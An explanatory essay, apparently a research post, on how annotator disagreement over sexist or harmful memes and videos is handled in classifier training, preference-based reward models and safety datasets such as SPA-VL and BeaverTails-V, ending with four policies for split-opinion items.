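One meme the model misclassified had the text "I crave a relationship with traditional gender roles." Four of six annotators called it directly sexist, one thought it condemned sexism and one said it wasn't sexist. The model gave "not sexist" a probability of 0.59. The picture might have clarified the stance, although vision-language models often make little use of pictures even when they have them.

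Training on label distributions doesn't necessarily help a model decide disputed cases. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo tested this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a collection of text posts. A model trained on majority labels and one trained on label distributions both scored about 80% on posts where annotators agreed and 58% on posts where they disagreed. A third model, which predicted each annotator's label separately, had a larger gap of 28 points.

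Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, in the design of the annotation. That may be right, but an accuracy of 58% on disputed posts doesn't necessarily mean the models failed. Suppose 60% of people would choose one of two labels and a panel of three splits two to one. The panel's majority label then matches the population's only 60% of the time, so a model that always predicted the more popular label would score 60%.

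In 2026 the EXIST organizers also supplied recordings of brain activity, heart rate and eye movements from people who had viewed the content. Fasulo and colleagues tested the brain recordings before building their system and found almost nothing useful. Recordings for memes with different majority labels looked nearly the same, and the one statistically significant difference, on intent, explained less than 1% of the variation. They tested only for simple linear patterns. They also grouped the recordings by majority label, so they could have missed a link between a person's reaction and that person's own vote.

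### Do larger models match split opinion better?

Unlike the EXIST systems, which learned from thousands of votes, the vision-language models that Ruiz and colleagues tested had received no training on the task. The test used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a state election in Germany. The models received the annotators' guidelines, frames from each video and its metadata, and answered the same five yes-or-no questions. Each model answered five times, with some randomness so that its answers could vary.

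Ruiz and colleagues divided the questions by whether annotator agreement was above an alpha of 0.667. For the two questions above that threshold, whether a post was political and whether it concerned the Saxony election, they compared each model's most common answer with the majority label. The other three questions asked whether a post was intolerant, whether it aimed to amuse or provoke, and whether it encouraged reflection. For these, they compared the share of "yes" answers among each model's five with the share of annotators who said "yes".

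They used two measures for the comparison. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over posts. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Both are 0 for a perfect match. If 60% of annotators say "yes" to a post, the scores are:

| Share of the model's answers that are "yes" | Brier score | JSD (nats) |
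|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Larger models did not consistently match split opinion better. These are the Brier scores for the three divisive questions, where lower is better and the number followed by "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Intolerant | Amusing or provocative | Encourages reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
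| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The middle-sized Gemma model clearly beat the largest on two questions. Among the Qwen models, the largest was best on two questions and the middle-sized one was best on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which helps when people agree but hurts when they don't.

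A system that answered "50%" for every post would never be off by more than 50 percentage points, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.25. All six models scored worse than 0.25 on the question about amusing or provocative posts.

The middle-sized models may also have done well for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Gemma 12B did as well as Gemma 27B on the two questions where annotators mostly agreed, so it may simply have been better at this task. Qwen 7B found only 72% of the political posts and 56% of the posts about Saxony, the lowest figures in the Qwen family. A model that rarely outputs "yes" will get a low Brier score on intolerance if few annotators call posts intolerant.

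The design makes it hard to isolate how models handle split votes. Ruiz and colleagues separated divisive questions from the rest but did not separate the posts in the same way, so the results for a divisive question include posts on which every annotator agreed. Also, asking a model the same question five times measures its consistency, which may have little to do with how people would vote. If asked, a model that always answers "yes" might still correctly estimate that only 60% of people would say yes.

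The study covers one dataset and two model families that are now old. The posts were videos, so the results may not apply to memes.

### How a split vote becomes a reward

Chatbot developers often train on preferences between two answers instead of labels. Suppose a user uploads the self-checkout meme and asks for more jokes like it. Answer A supplies them and answer B declines. If 60% of people prefer A, developers can convert this into a difference in reward using the Bradley-Terry model:

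P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Setting the left side to 0.6 gives a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The gap in reward between A and B is the same whether everyone leans slightly toward A or two groups hold firm opposite views. In the first case, each person might choose A six times out of ten if asked repeatedly, and few would mind getting B. In the second, 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. The reward doesn't record that answering with A would disappoint the same 40% every time. Telling these cases apart requires repeated votes from the same people and a way to link each person's votes across items.

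Training can then turn a modest preference into near-certain behavior. Developers usually reward preferred answers and penalize the model, with weight β, for drifting from its original behavior. At the best balance between the reward and the penalty, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.1 to train a vision-language model on safety preferences. At that value, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave A and B equally often would then give A 98% of the time.

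Actual training may not reach this balance, but the calculation shows that keeping every vote doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior will reflect the split. Keeping only majority labels would widen the gap to 0.61 with panels of three and 1.70 with panels of 25.

### Whose preferences are in the safety data?

SPA-VL contains 100,788 comparisons, each between two answers to a question about a picture. Many of the questions are harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 12 models and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, instead of a panel of people to choose the less harmful answer in each pair. If the two were equally harmless, GPT-4V was asked to choose the more helpful one.

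They asked GPT-4V to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept the pair only if GPT-4V made the same choice both times. They discarded ties. When GPT-4V refused to judge, they used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision instead.

These checks remove choices that depend on the order of the answers, but they probably also remove many close calls, which are most likely to divide people. The team also deliberately paired answers from models with different safety records, which would make the remaining choices even easier. This may explain why people agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of pairs when the team tested 530 pairs for each of three question types. The test compared people with GPT-4V, so it doesn't show how often people would disagree with one another.

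A preference also shows only which answer is better, so the chosen answer can still be unsafe. An AI safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe RLHF-V* that consistent safety labels are hard to collect because annotators focus on different parts of a picture and interpret it differently. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety for each pair of answers, along with severity levels (minor, moderate and severe). *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on about 30,000 of its examples.

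Ji and colleagues use the two preferences to train two models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. They also train the harm model on labels of safe and unsafe, so that a score of zero separates the two. They then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harm score at or below zero. During training, the weight on safety rises when answers are too harmful and falls when they are safe enough.

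This separates two questions that a single preference would mix, but it doesn't help when people disagree about safety itself. Severity levels can soften that disagreement, because two annotators who would have split between "safe" and "unsafe" may differ by only one step. But the levels can depend on the same disputed judgments. For discriminatory pictures, "minor" covers mild stereotypes without offensive intent, and people often disagree about intent.

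It is also unclear how much human disagreement BeaverTails-V contains. Ji and colleagues mention expert labels for the severity of the pictures. For the answers, they cite research on text chatbots showing that an AI judge can match human preferences, which suggests that GPT-4o did much of the labeling. Their published instructions for comparing answers forbid ties, so the judge must pick a winner even when two answers seem equally safe.

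The safety preferences were harder to learn than the helpfulness ones. With 5,000 examples, the helpfulness model predicted 82% of preferences correctly and the harm model 55%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000, the figures were 86% and 80%. The safety labels may be less consistent, or the rules behind them may be more complicated.

GPT-4o also judged the trained chatbots' answers, so the reported improvements show that the chatbots moved toward answers that GPT-4o rates as good. The dataset contains no judgments from people who disagree with GPT-4o about a joke or a stereotype, so a better training method could not recover their views.

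### Four policies for a split item

A model could handle a split item in at least four ways. Asked whether the self-checkout meme is demeaning, it might reply:

| Policy | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | "Yes, it demeans old people." |
| Predict the distribution | "About 60% of people would say yes." |
| Apply a stated rule or community's view | "Your rule doesn't cover jokes about age, so it's allowed." |
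| Ask for context | "Who posted it, and where?" |

**Following the majority** works best when a platform has a clear rule and needs one decision, because voting removes many random mistakes. If three annotators each misapply the rule 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong about 3% of the time. The main objection is that when people disagree over values, the same group can lose every vote. If only older people find jokes about old age demeaning, and they are a minority of annotators, the majority will keep overruling the people the jokes are about, and the filter will allow the jokes.

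**Predicting the distribution** of labels helps a platform choose which items people should review. The platform could let a model decide the clear cases and send a moderator anything that the model predicts 30% to 70% of annotators would call harmful. But the cutoff for removal depends on how bad the platform considers each kind of mistake, which the votes don't measure. If it considers leaving up a harmful meme three times as bad as removing a harmless one, it should remove anything above 25%. If it considers removing a harmless meme three times as bad as leaving up a harmful one, the cutoff is 75%.

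This reasoning also treats 60% as the probability that the meme is harmful. That makes sense if annotators are uncertain about a fact, such as who the joke is about. If they understand the meme the same way but hold different values, 60% describes how opinion is divided in the population, and there may be no correct answer to assign a probability to. The labels can also differ from the categories the platform needs. In EXIST, "sexist" includes memes that condemn sexism, so a filter that removed every meme with a high predicted share of "sexist" labels would also remove criticism of sexism.

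Some minority votes are just errors. If annotators click the wrong button 5% of the time on memes that everyone considers harmless, a model trained on the vote distributions would learn to predict that about 5% of people object to these memes, when nobody does.

**Applying a stated rule or community's view** helps most when annotators disagree overall but mostly agree within their groups. For example, if 60% of annotators find the meme demeaning, that could be 90% of one group and 30% of another of equal size. If it is 60% in both groups, naming one adds no information. The main objection is that models have not been shown to do this well for communities. In Bui and colleagues' test, naming a country did not bring models closer to that country's labels, and the model in the DIVE steering test matched every group about equally. A model might also replace a community's range of opinion with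 a stereotype.

Written rules are a safer basis for labels than the judgments of communities, because anyone can check the model's answer against the rules. Annotators with detailed guidelines also agree much more often, which gives the model clearer examples. People who object to a rule can argue with whoever wrote it.

**Asking for context** is best when people disagree because they lack information, such as whether the man's own colleagues posted the self-checkout meme. The main objections are that context won't settle a disagreement about values and that a filter checking millions of posts usually has nobody to ask. People who post hateful memes can also lie about their reasons.

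In a conversation, though, a model can often ask for missing context, and I think developers should train models to do this more. That would require different training data. Rastogi and colleagues let annotators choose "unsure" when they lacked context or couldn't judge the picture, but an option like that is of little use if the team then discards those answers. Preference data can also discourage questions. The helpfulness scale printed in *Safe RLHF-V* runs from 0 to 3, where 0 means the reply contributes nothing toward solving the problem. A judge using it might give "Who posted this?" a 0 or a 1, even when the model needs that information to answer well.
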